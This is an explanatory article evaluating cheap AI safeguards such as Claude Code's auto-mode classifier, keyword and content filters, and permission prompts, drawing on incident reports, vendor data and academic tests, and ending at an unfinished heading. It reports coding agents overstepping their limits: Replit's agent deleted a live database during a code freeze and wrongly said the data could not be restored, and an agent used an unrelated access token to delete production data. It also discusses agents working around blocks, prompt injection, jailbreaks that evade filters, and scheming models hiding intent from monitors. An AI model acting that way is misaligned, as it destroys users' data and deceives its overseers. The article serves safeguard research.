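# The value and hazards of AI safeguards that catch only clumsy failures

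## What counts as a weak safeguard, and what is a clumsy failure?

AI safeguards are checks meant to prevent a language model from causing harm. Some screen what users type or what the model writes back, and others decide which commands the model may run on a computer. Many are cheap, such as a list of forbidden words, a small program that scores each message, or a box that asks the user to click "approve". A weak safeguard catches a useful share of undisguised failures, but few of those that someone has designed, or a model has learned, to evade it. Researchers disagree about how much these checks help, and some suspect that they make the remaining danger harder to see.

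A small accident with a coding agent illustrates what a clumsy failure is. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is a program in which a language model does programming work by issuing commands on a real computer. A user asked it to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a codebase, stored either on the programmer's own machine or, as remote branches, on a server that colleagues share. The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, adapts the case from the company's internal incident log. It explains that auto mode, a newer automatic check, would block the command because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local copies.

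The check doesn't need to be sophisticated to do this. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, are allowed without review, as are edits inside the project folder. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a second model, which is instructed to lean toward blocking. It first gives a one-word verdict, block or allow, and reasons at length only about the actions it has flagged. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it.

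The accident was easy to stop because the agent concealed nothing. The command contained the word "delete". A clumsy failure is a harmful act like this, with no serious attempt to avoid detection. It may be an accident, an honest mistake or low-effort misuse. The opposite is deliberate evasion, in which a user, an outside attacker or a model shapes behavior to get past a check.

### How the common checks decide

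*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) surveys the filters that companies put around language models. It sorts the filters by when they act (before the model receives the input, while it is computing, or after it has answered) and by what makes the decision (a fixed rule, a trained classifier, or another language model).

Keyword lists are the simplest fixed rules. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes the word filter that Amazon's cloud business sells. Customers turn on a ready-made list of profanities or supply their own words, such as a competitor's name, and the filter blocks prompts and responses that contain an exact match. AWS also offers content filters and a setting for avoiding whole topics, so customers need not rely on the list alone.

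A keyword list flags a word regardless of context. OpenAI once had a list of people's names that ended a ChatGPT conversation with an error whenever one of them came up. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) tentatively traced the practice to an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue because ChatGPT falsely described him as a convicted briber. One blocked name was David Mayer, which hundreds of people may share. A teacher with a pupil of that name could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. OpenAI called the block on that name a glitch and removed it.

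Exact-match filters apply the same rule to longer passages. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, can check its suggestions against public code. According to GitHub, the system compares a suggestion and its surrounding code, about 150 characters, with an index of all public repositories on the site. Typically, under 1% of suggestions match.

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, tested this kind of rule. They built a filter that checks each next word-piece as the model writes. If adding it would complete a sequence stored from the training data, the model must choose another. The filter took up only 1.6 gigabytes for an 800-gigabyte training set, because it stored only sequences that occur more than once. It stopped exact copying, but the model often produced near-copies instead, sometimes in response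 to prompts that weren't trying to get around the filter. Separately, the researchers counted memorized passages in unfiltered output using a looser definition that includes near-copies, and found up to twice as many as under the exact definition. They warn that the looser definition may count too many or too few. More generally, a filter can detect everything that meets its definition of harm and still miss much of the harm that people care about.

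Small classifiers learn from examples so that they can be less literal than rules. Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M* describes a model with 86 million parameters in its main body, small enough by current standards that a developer can run it before every call to the large model without special hardware. Meta trained it on two groups of examples, ordinary web text and user prompts in one and known attacks in the other, and it sorts new inputs by how closely they resemble each group. The successor also comes in a 22-million-parameter version, which prevents a slightly smaller share of attacks. Meta warns in the older model's documentation that it is "not immune to adaptive attacks", meaning attacks that someone has adjusted to the filter.

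Instructions in the system prompt, the text that a developer places ahead of every conversation, take less work to add than any of these. An example is "Never delete files without asking." No separate program enforces the rule, and the model that might break it also interprets it while trying to finish a task. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) say that an agent optimized to complete a task is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. They give this as a reason for using a separate reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

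With permission prompts, the agent stops, displays the command and waits for a person to approve or reject it. In principle this is the most intelligent check, since the user knows what they wanted. In practice users were accepting 93% of Claude Code's prompts in March 2026, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August. Most prompts concern safe commands, so a high approval rate does not by itself prove inattention, but the same publication reports an experiment in which paid testers stopped 13.6% of plainly dangerous commands and auto mode stopped 89%. Trębacz and colleagues add that tired users also switch the prompts off or write standing permissions so broad that few commands trigger one, which is worse than clicking through them.

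### Two ways to be wrong

Each of these checks makes two kinds of error. The miss rate (the false-negative rate in statistics) is the share of harmful cases that a check lets through. The false-alarm rate (the false-positive rate) is the share of harmless cases that it blocks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coding agent attempts 10,000 actions in a month and a simple check screens them all.

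| Actions attempted | Blocked | Let through | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 harmful, nothing hidden | 32 | 8 | Miss rate 20% |
| 10 harmful, shaped to get past the check | 1 | 9 | Miss rate 90% |
| 9,950 harmless | 199 | 9,751 | False-alarm rate 2% |

Even with a false-alarm rate of 2%, only 33 of the 232 alarms, about one in seven, are correct, because harmless actions are so much more common than harmful ones. A person who has to deal with all 232 will soon expect the next one to be false. Lowering the false-alarm rate usually raises the miss rate, and vice versa. For example, a check that blocks everything misses no harmful actions but also stops every harmless one. Auto mode handles this trade-off in two steps. Its fast filter blocks too much on purpose, and a slower reasoning step then clears most of the false alarms but lets a few more dangerous actions through.

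The check in the table also has no single miss rate. Its rate is 34% across all 50 harmful actions, but that would change if attackers became more common, even if the check stayed the same. Published numbers usually describe one population or the other. Wang and colleagues report a "pass guardrail rate", which counts only jailbreaks, deliberate attempts to get a model to break its safety rules. Anthropic's main test of auto mode used real cases in which an agent had overstepped while trying to help. Both numbers are miss rates, but comparing them would reveal very little about which check is better.

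### Where harmful actions come from

Anthropic's March 2026 account gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous.

The first kind is overeager behavior, in which the agent understands the goal and tries to reach it, but goes further than the user would approve. In one case from the log, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Anthropic calls this tricky to catch because the action looks like reasonable problem-solving and has no hostile reasoning behind it.

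An agent makes an honest mistake when it has the facts wrong, such as when it mistakes a shared resource for a test copy or a colleague's branch for its own. This may be what happened when a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which nearly destroyed someone else's work.

In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read, redirecting the agent to the attacker's purpose. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, treats this as a separate problem from accidental damage, and a more worrying one.

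The last possibility is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice, though it tests every model for misalignment.

The remedy in all four cases is to block the action, but Anthropic tuned its classifier for overeager behavior and honest mistakes, the two kinds for which it had specific examples. Trębacz and colleagues write more bluntly that nobody should understand OpenAI's equivalent as protection against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intent, because a scheming model's request for approval may look benign.

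Human users also belong on the list. A careless user gives a vague order or pastes in something private. A casually malicious one asks outright for something forbidden and may or may not give up after a refusal. A determined one studies the refusal and tries again with a better request. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) note in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that some people fall into a gray area, feeding a system hostile inputs merely out of curiosity or for amusement.

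In judging a weak safeguard, effort at concealment matters more than intent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sorts risks by intent for other purposes. In misuse the user is the adversary, in misalignment the AI is, and in mistakes nobody is. (The paper adds a fourth group, structural risks, for harms that no single person or system causes.) A malicious user who types a forbidden request in plain words has failed clumsily. So has a misaligned model that does its damage in the open, and the paper explicitly counts harm without any attempt to hide it as a form of misalignment. An overeager agent may mean well and still look for a way around a block.

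### Weak against whom

A safeguard is therefore weak only relative to a particular opponent. In the *Preface to the Second Edition* of his textbook *Applied Cryptography*, Schneier (1996) distinguished cryptography that keeps out a kid sister from cryptography that keeps out major governments. His book was about the second kind, but the first is enough if the sister is the only opponent. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* similarly advises AI developers that a claim about what a safeguard prevents is more valuable if it specifies the threat actors and the underlying assumptions.

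Engineers have long drawn a related line between safety and security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) distinguishes the two by cause, assigning unintentional failures to safety and intentional attacks to security. Qi and colleagues find the same division in aviation, power grids and nuclear energy, where separate treaties and legal frameworks developed for each. They also write that safety protects the world from the system, while security protects the system from outsiders. The two overlap, since an attacker who breaks into a system may use it to hurt someone.

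Accidents follow fairly stable frequencies, so an engineer can count past failures to estimate future ones. A fault that ordinary use triggers once in a million times is a small problem for most purposes, but an attacker who finds it can trigger it every time. Qi and colleagues conclude that safety work can rely on averages while security work has to plan for the worst case, and that a filter should be graded separately on each. In their view, the filters of the day reduced accidental harm, and critics were wrong to conclude otherwise from the filters' failure to withstand attack. They cite a precedent from image recognition, where a defense that attackers had already beaten still made the system substantially more robust to ordinary image corruption.

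The same paper sets out the security side's reply, which is that it makes sense to study jailbreaks before the answers they expose are dangerous. If developers rely on the same kind of guardrail for much more capable models, its failure will matter a great deal more. This is a response to critics of jailbreak research, who say that little follows from a jailbreak because the bomb-making advice a jailbroken chatbot gives is naive and impractical.

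### Three claims to test

The case for weak safeguards is that they reduce harm. Whether they do depends on how many failures are clumsy and on what the safeguard replaces. According to Anthropic, auto mode is a substantial improvement for someone who had turned off all permission prompts, but arguably a step back for someone who had been reading each one carefully.

The opposing claim is that weak safeguards give false assurance. Ippolito and colleagues made this claim about exact-match filters in the title of their paper. It is close to Schneier's idea of security theater, measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. A high miss rate alone is little evidence of false assurance, because a check that misses half of all harmful actions doesn't mislead people who know that figure. The harm comes when people take less care because the check is there, or treat the lack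 of an alert as proof that nothing is wrong.

The remaining claim is that weak safeguards lead to subtler failures. This could be partly because they stop the obvious ones. In the table above, hidden actions make up 10 of the 50 harmful attempts but 9 of the 17 that get through, even though the AI system's behavior hasn't changed. A stronger version of the claim is that safeguards may change that behavior when they are used in training. Shah and colleagues advise caution about using a monitor's verdicts as a training signal, because the AI system may learn to hide the bad behavior instead of dropping it.

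## How well do cheap checks stop the accidents of AI agents?

Coding agents are a good test of whether weak safeguards reduce harm, because their accidents tend to be conspicuous. In July 2025 the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, a company whose product builds software from plain-language descriptions. His project was under a code freeze, so nobody was supposed to change the live system. The agent deleted the live database anyway, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It also wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive then announced an automatic separation between development databases, which programmers experiment on, and production databases, which customers rely on. With that separation in place, the agent could have deleted only test data, even if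 it ignored the freeze.

In April 2026 an agent did similar damage to PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it ran into a credentials problem. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds. The next day, a Saturday, PocketOS's customers had renters arriving whose bookings they could no longer look up.

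Two simple checks were missing. Railway's website held every deletion for 48 hours so that customers could undo it, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. The agent's token also gave access to everything in the account, although PocketOS had created it only to manage web domains. Crane complains that Railway offered no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower ones existed but that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Railway recovered the data and now applies the 48-hour delay to the interface as well. One weak safeguard had been in place, a set of written rules against running destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but it didn't stop the agent.

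A backup was enough in a milder case from late 2026. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and Claude deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. The files later turned up in Dropbox, an online storage service, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

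These measures limit what an agent can reach or make its mistakes reversible, without having to judge whether a command is sensible. But somebody has to set them up in advance for each system, and the 48-hour delay on Railway's website didn't help because the agent didn't go through the website. Undoing an action also can't make a leaked password secret again. So there is still a role for checks that examine each action as the agent attempts it.

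How often agents overstep depends heavily on the product. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on harmless requests in 500 scenarios, each with a tempting action that the user hadn't authorized. When asked to tidy a folder that contained rubbish and the only copy of some production passwords, three of the four agents deleted the passwords. Across about 7,500 runs with permission checks switched off, three of the agents overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model. The fourth, OpenHands, which asks before it continues, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. Because the scenarios were designed as traps, ordinary work should produce fewer accidents.

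The simplest safeguard of all, stating in the prompt exactly what the user had authorized, did surprisingly well in the same study. Claude Code overstepped in none of the paired scenarios with that passage, compared with 17.1% when the researchers deleted it. They treat this as a flaw in any test that includes such a passage, since the agent may just be matching the text. Still, the result suggests that a specific permission works better than a general prohibition like the one at PocketOS.

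### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode is unusually well documented, because Anthropic has published its design and error rates and two university groups have since tested it. Auto mode does not check read-only actions, edits inside the project, or actions covered by the user's own standing permissions. Project edits are exempt because the programmer can reverse them with version control, which records changes to a codebase. Auto mode suspends the broadest standing permissions, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check. Anthropic found that by June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule of this kind, which effectively lets the agent run any code.

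Everything else goes to the second model, the classifier, which follows fixed instructions. It first compares the action with more than twenty rules, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and interfering with shared systems. It then looks for exceptions, such as installing a package that the project already lists, and finally checks whether the user authorized the action. Anthropic made this last test strict, so anything the user hasn't asked for counts as unauthorized, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an order.

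The fast pass gives a one-word verdict. If it allows the command, the command runs. Otherwise the classifier runs again on the same material, with a new final instruction to reason carefully, and this second verdict is final.

Besides the agent's explanations, Anthropic withholds the results of the agent's commands, including the files and web pages it has read, because an outside attacker's text would reach the classifier through them. The classifier therefore lacks some context. If an agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, for example, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up. When Anthropic tried supplying the explanations and results, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. When it tried supplying only the commands, without the user's messages, the classifier missed the least but blocked things that users had plainly asked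 for.

After a block, the agent is told why and instructed to find a safer way instead of working around the refusal, so a false alarm usually leads to only one retry. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode stops the agent and hands control to the user, or ends the run if no user is present. Anthropic describes an internal case in which an agent tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (groups of programs running on a computing cluster) and had queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

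### What the classifier misses

In March 2026 Anthropic reported error rates for the fast pass alone and for both passes together, on three sets of actions.

| Actions tested | Type of error | Fast pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

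The careful pass reviews only the actions that the fast pass has flagged. It can clear those actions but can't block any others, so it reduces false alarms but raises the miss rate whenever it clears a dangerous action. The trade-off is still a good one. Judging by the published rates, the careful pass clears about 95% of the harmless actions that the fast pass flagged and about 11% of the dangerous ones. Over 10,000 ordinary actions, this reduces false alarms from roughly 850 to 40.

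Honest accidents got through three times as often as staged leaks, even though many of the leaks were disguised. Sending a company's passwords to an unknown web address is wrong whatever the user asked for, so the classifier only has to recognize the action. A clumsy failure such as an overeager action can be entirely open and still be harder to catch, because it usually extends something the user did ask for, and the classifier has to decide how far the request goes. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, an instruction to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes) does not mention a force-push, which overwrites the existing history of the code, but the classifier may treat it as permission for one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found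 no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, about nine of which were missed. A standard confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out accidents that nobody noticed.

Counting how often a check blocks an agent is no substitute for testing whether it stops accidents. Anthropic says that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its business customers, include at least one block, and offers this as evidence that the check is useful. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with 26 harmless actions would include a block.

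By August Anthropic had given the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved changes. Some of these changes came from a two-week test in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks, which Anthropic used to strengthen the classifier, and held back another set for a retest. On the held-back set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The retest makes this more convincing than an improvement on known attacks alone. But Apollo designed its attacks to be malicious, so the gain may not carry over to well-meant actions where it is unclear whether the user consented.

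Anthropic also commissioned a test of prompt injection from a firm called Trajectory Labs. In July 2026 the firm ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with all permission checks off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the models themselves provided nearly all of the protection in this test. Willison, who had predicted a disaster from such attacks in 2026, wrote that he would like more independent confirmation.

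### Compared with a person clicking "approve"

Auto mode makes a decision that users used to make, so its misses matter less if people miss more. To compare the two, Anthropic hired 1,053 professionals through a research vendor without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did nothing if approved. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%). Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and testers stopped only six that it let through. Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session but about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

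Researchers call this decline approval fatigue, and it isn't limited to paid testers. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when in a hurry. Other users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, since the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt showed a command that gave the user little idea of its effects. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks off.

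People reject more of an agent's requests when they have something worth reading. Claude Code users reject 3% of individual prompts but 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. They may reject a plan for many reasons besides danger, but they are at least paying attention to it.

The experiment has weaknesses. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had nothing of their own to lose, and someone guarding a company's live database might well refuse more than 13.6%. If people who click quickly were also more likely to reach fifty prompts, part of the decline reflects that difference between testers rather than fatigue. Anthropic was testing its own product shortly before making it the default, and it chose clearly dangerous commands, for which the question of consent hardly arises. But even if the testers had caught four times as many commands, they would have caught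 only 54%, still far short of 89%.

Anthropic's other comparison used real work sessions from May and June 2026. The company's safety system had flagged all of them, and all came from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session, counting it as serious if it was at least roughly as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

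This fits the experiment but is weaker evidence. Nobody assigned users to a mode at random, so the two groups may have differed in experience or in the riskiness of their work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. If the safety system flags harmless auto mode sessions more readily, the auto mode percentage will be lower even if auto mode has prevented nothing.

### Tests by outsiders

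University researchers found much worse results. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 requests with a clear aim but often a vague target, such as cancelling "my stale job" on a cluster where other people's jobs had similar names. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 19.8% of the authorized ones. More than a third of the 253 were file edits inside the project, which skip the classifier by design. The agent edited files when the usual command was unavailable, and wasn't trying to avoid the check. Among the actions the classifier did examine, it still missed 70.3% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorized ones.

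The benefit to the user was correspondingly small. The agent completed 29.7% of tasks safely with no permission check and 32.8% with auto mode. The whole gain came from requests to restart services, where safe completions rose from 43.8% to 59.4%. On the other three types of task, auto mode made no difference or slightly lowered the rate.

Ji and colleagues say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Their requests focus on judging consent, which Anthropic had found to be the classifier's main weakness. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, had also listed ambiguous intent as a likely cause of misses. Most real requests are less likely to mislead the classifier. The test also dates from April 2026, before Anthropic gave the classifier more context, so the classifier might do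 better today.

In October, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) described a different blind spot. The command "make clean" is routinely used to remove temporary files, but a project file called the Makefile determines what it deletes, which may include the source code. A check that reads only the request and the command cannot detect this, however strict it is. The researchers built 102 tasks in which an ordinary command causes hidden damage of this sort. With no check, 71.6% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 62.7% with auto mode. On a broader set of 682 tasks, which included leaks, sabotaged instructions and plain mistakes, the rates were 19.7% with no check and 14.8% with auto mode.

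Wu and colleagues propose a check called Caper, which runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace and records what happens. A language model reads the record and decides whether to keep or discard the result. Harm fell to 7.8% on the hidden-damage tasks and 6.7% on the broader set. Each hidden-damage task also had a harmless version with the same request and command, and Caper blocked only 1% of these. The median approval takes 3.2 seconds, about as long as the same model needs to decide without the record.

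They also tested a system that shows the agent a summary of its file changes after each command and lets it undo them. This halved the harm on the hidden-damage tasks. On the broader set, harm occurred in 21.2% of tasks, slightly more than with no check. The researchers attribute this to passwords that had already left the machine.

Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier and another company's model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent, so these figures don't measure the product that Anthropic sells. They also had a system of their own to promote. In the most informative comparison, they replaced the built-in classifier with Caper inside Claude Code and changed nothing else. Harm on the hidden-damage tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%, which is strong evidence that the problem was what the classifier could read, not how well it reasoned. The choice of agent also mattered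 a great deal. On the broader set with no check, DeepSeek-V3.2 caused harm in 52.7% of tasks, against 19.7% for GLM-5.3-Flash, a larger difference than any check in the study made on that set.

### No check, a tired reviewer or a careful one

Compared with running an agent unchecked, auto mode helped in all of these tests, but by very different amounts. It stopped about five in six of the real overeager actions at Anthropic. In the outside tests, it reduced the share of harmed tasks by five to nine percentage points, or raised safe completions by three. Anthropic's cases came from everyday work at one company, while the outside groups built theirs around difficult distinctions. An ordinary user's results probably fall between the two.

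The case for auto mode is strongest when the alternative is a tired reviewer, because the classifier stays far ahead even after a generous correction to the August experiment. Neither outside group tested human reviewers on its tasks. People would probably do better than the classifier at telling whose job or branch is involved, but they would do no better with "make clean" if they saw only the prompt.

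None of these studies measured a careful reviewer working on their own project. Such a person knows which branches are theirs and can read the Makefile before answering, which would address both weaknesses found in the outside tests. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. But according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan by November 12, 2026, so a careful reviewer who has never changed the setting now has to switch auto mode off to get the prompts back.

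## Do weak filters stop people who misuse AI without much effort?

When an AI agent tries to delete the wrong branch by mistake, blocking the command usually prevents the harm. But people who ask a chatbot for something forbidden do so deliberately, and after a refusal they can reword the request or switch to another product. Many may not bother. If most would-be misusers are bored, curious or acting on impulse, making misuse slower and more annoying may be enough to put them off, and a filter that any expert can get past could still prevent most of the misuse.

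How much a weak filter helps depends on how many people it catches and how many of them then give up. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot for help with something harmful, and its filter catches 900 of them on the first try. If 70% of the 900 give up and the rest find another way, the filter has stopped 630 people. If all 900 find another way, it has stopped nobody, even though its miss rate is still only 10%. Harm may also fall by less than the number of people does, because those who keep going are likely to be more determined or more skilled, and each may do more damage than the people who gave up would have done.

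A laboratory test can measure how many prompts a filter catches, but not how many people give up after being blocked. The best evidence on how people respond to small obstacles comes from outside AI, where researchers have counted deaths before and after a government introduced one.

### Smaller packs of painkillers

Paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) is a common painkiller that can destroy the liver in an overdose. In September 1998 the UK government limited packs to 32 tablets in pharmacies and 16 in other shops. This was a weak safeguard, since anyone could visit a second shop. The government had some reason to expect the limit to work, because many overdose survivors had told interviewers that they acted on impulse and took what was already in the house.

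*Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol on poisoning deaths* (Hawton, Bergen and colleagues, 2013) compares paracetamol deaths in England and Wales after the law with the number that the earlier trend predicted. It counts deaths that coroners recorded as suicide or as of undetermined intent. There were about 17 fewer a quarter than predicted, a reduction of 43%, which adds up to 765 fewer deaths over eleven and a quarter years. Part of that reduction depends on the assumption that deaths would otherwise have kept rising, but assuming no further rise still gives a reduction of 35%.

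But the law does not seem to have made people give up. *A multicentre programme of clinical and public health research* (Gunnell, Hawton and Bennewith, 2013) reports that non-fatal paracetamol overdoses at Oxford's general hospital averaged 567 a year before the law and 602 a year after it, although the number of tablets people took fell. By contrast, *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025), an overview of 20 systematic reviews, cites six studies of hospital admissions after the law, five of which found reductions of 11% to 31%. Most of those studies followed patients for only a year or two, while the Oxford figures cover eleven years.

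So the best-known success of friction may have worked mainly by making each attempt less dangerous. An AI filter could do something similar if it let misusers get only poor results. Smaller packs also have the advantage of reducing what is in the cupboard long before a crisis, whereas a filter has to work when someone asks.

More recent interviews suggest who a limit like this affects. Brand, Bale and colleagues (2024), in *Self-poisoning with paracetamol in England*, studied 127 people who came to the Oxford hospital after a paracetamol overdose. Of these, 77% had used tablets from home. The smaller group who had bought tablets for the purpose scored higher on a scale of suicidal intent and took about twice as many tablets. A large impulsive majority and a determined minority who do themselves more harm are what we would expect from the friction argument.

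Whether the law caused the fall in deaths is disputed. *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning* (Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed, 2007) found that deaths involving aspirin and antidepressants fell similarly. Aspirin is a poor comparison, because the government limited its packs too. Antidepressants are a better one, because they were available only on prescription and the pack limits didn't apply to them. A commentary published alongside the study, *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?* (Buckley and Gunnell, 2007), said readers "could be forgiven for being puzzled" by this doubt, because paracetamol deaths had fallen from an average of 212 a year to 154. But the size of the fall doesn't show whether it would have happened without the law.

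Hawton and colleagues, who had five more years of data, offer a better answer. Deaths from other drugs also fell by 25% over the same period, but without the abrupt drop in paracetamol deaths when the law took effect, and adjusting for them barely changed the estimate. However, the abrupt drop disappears if the analysis starts from January 1998, when the packs began to change, so the timing is weaker evidence than it seems. A cruder correction assumes that paracetamol deaths would have fallen by the same 25% without the law. The law would then account for roughly 320 of the estimated 765 fewer deaths. It probably saved lives, though perhaps far fewer than 765.

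The limit's effect also depends on how easily people can get around it. Researchers found no effect on deaths in Scotland. Ireland introduced even smaller packs in 2001, of 24 and 12 tablets, but Gunnell and colleagues found no major difference in the size of overdoses between the two countries. People in Ireland had generally used more packs, so the researchers asked whether shops there followed the sales rules less strictly.

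### How many malicious prompts the filters catch

The evidence on AI filters mostly concerns how much they catch. *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, compares the filters that three large, unnamed cloud platforms provide for customers who build on language models. Unit 42 turned on every safety filter at its strictest level and sent the same 1,123 prompts to all three platforms. The results date from before March 10, 2025.

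| Platform | Malicious prompts the input filter caught | Harmless prompts it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 of 123 (52.8%) | 1 of 1,000 (0.1%) |
| 2 | 112 of 123 (91.1%) | 6 of 1,000 (0.6%) |
| 3 | 114 of 123 (92.7%) | 131 of 1,000 (13.1%) |

Platform 2 caught almost as many malicious prompts as Platform 3, with far fewer false alarms. Of the 131 harmless prompts that Platform 3 blocked, 95 were mathematics questions. If one prompt in a thousand is malicious, then at these rates Platform 3 would catch about 16 more malicious prompts per million than Platform 2, but block about 125,000 more harmless ones. Blocking that many harmless prompts would frustrate customers, and a company would probably relax the settings, so tests at the strictest settings may overstate the protection that most of the platform's users get.

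It isn't clear whether casual misusers would get past the filters more or less often than the prompts in this test. Unit 42 took its malicious prompts from a public collection of jailbreaks and kept only those that had already worked on a language model. Most casual misusers would presumably write something easier to catch. But the platforms' engineers could have seen the same collection and tuned their filters to it. Palo Alto Networks sells products for protecting AI systems, so it has a reason to find fault with the platforms' own filters. That makes the two rates above 90% somewhat more believable, since they don't help its sales.

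Unit 42 also tested filters on the models' answers, with the input filters off. The output filters caught two harmful responses on Platform 1, one on Platform 2 and none on Platform 3. These counts are low partly because in many cases the model had already refused, so the filter had nothing harmful to catch. Testing a filter on its own therefore can't show how well the whole system works.

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested filters and models together. They assembled 417 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic, and applied a range of published jailbreak methods to the harmful ones. They argue that a jailbreak should count as successful only if the prompt gets past an input filter, the model gives a harmful answer, and that answer gets past an output filter. Earlier studies had usually required only the harmful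 answer.

By that standard, nearly every method they tested was detectable by at least one filter. The method that worked best against Mistral-7B, a small model whose weights anyone can download, succeeded 99% of the time when the model had no filter. Five of the six filters caught it 100% of the time, rounded to the nearest percentage point.

The choice of filter made a large difference. Across nine jailbreak methods and five downloadable models, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, used as a filter, missed at most 9% of prompts for any combination of method and model. Llama Guard, which Meta trained to spot unsafe content, missed up to 45%, and OpenAI's moderation service missed up to 81%. A miss means that the filter flagged neither the prompt nor the answer, whether or not the answer was harmful. The two combinations with 81% misses produced harmful answers only 12% and 19% of the time without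 a filter, so a user's chance of success with them can't be higher than that, however poor the filter.

Xin and colleagues see a trade-off in which jailbreaks that are better at avoiding detection tend to be worse at getting harmful answers. If that holds generally, even a filter that misses a lot makes misuse harder, because the attacker has to satisfy two conflicting demands. But the inventors of these jailbreaks mostly designed them to beat models, not these filters, and a determined attacker would adapt. Guard models may also be less accurate on new kinds of prompts. The results apply best to someone who copies a published jailbreak without changing it, which is about as much effort as many casual misusers are likely to make.

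### What criminals' own logs show

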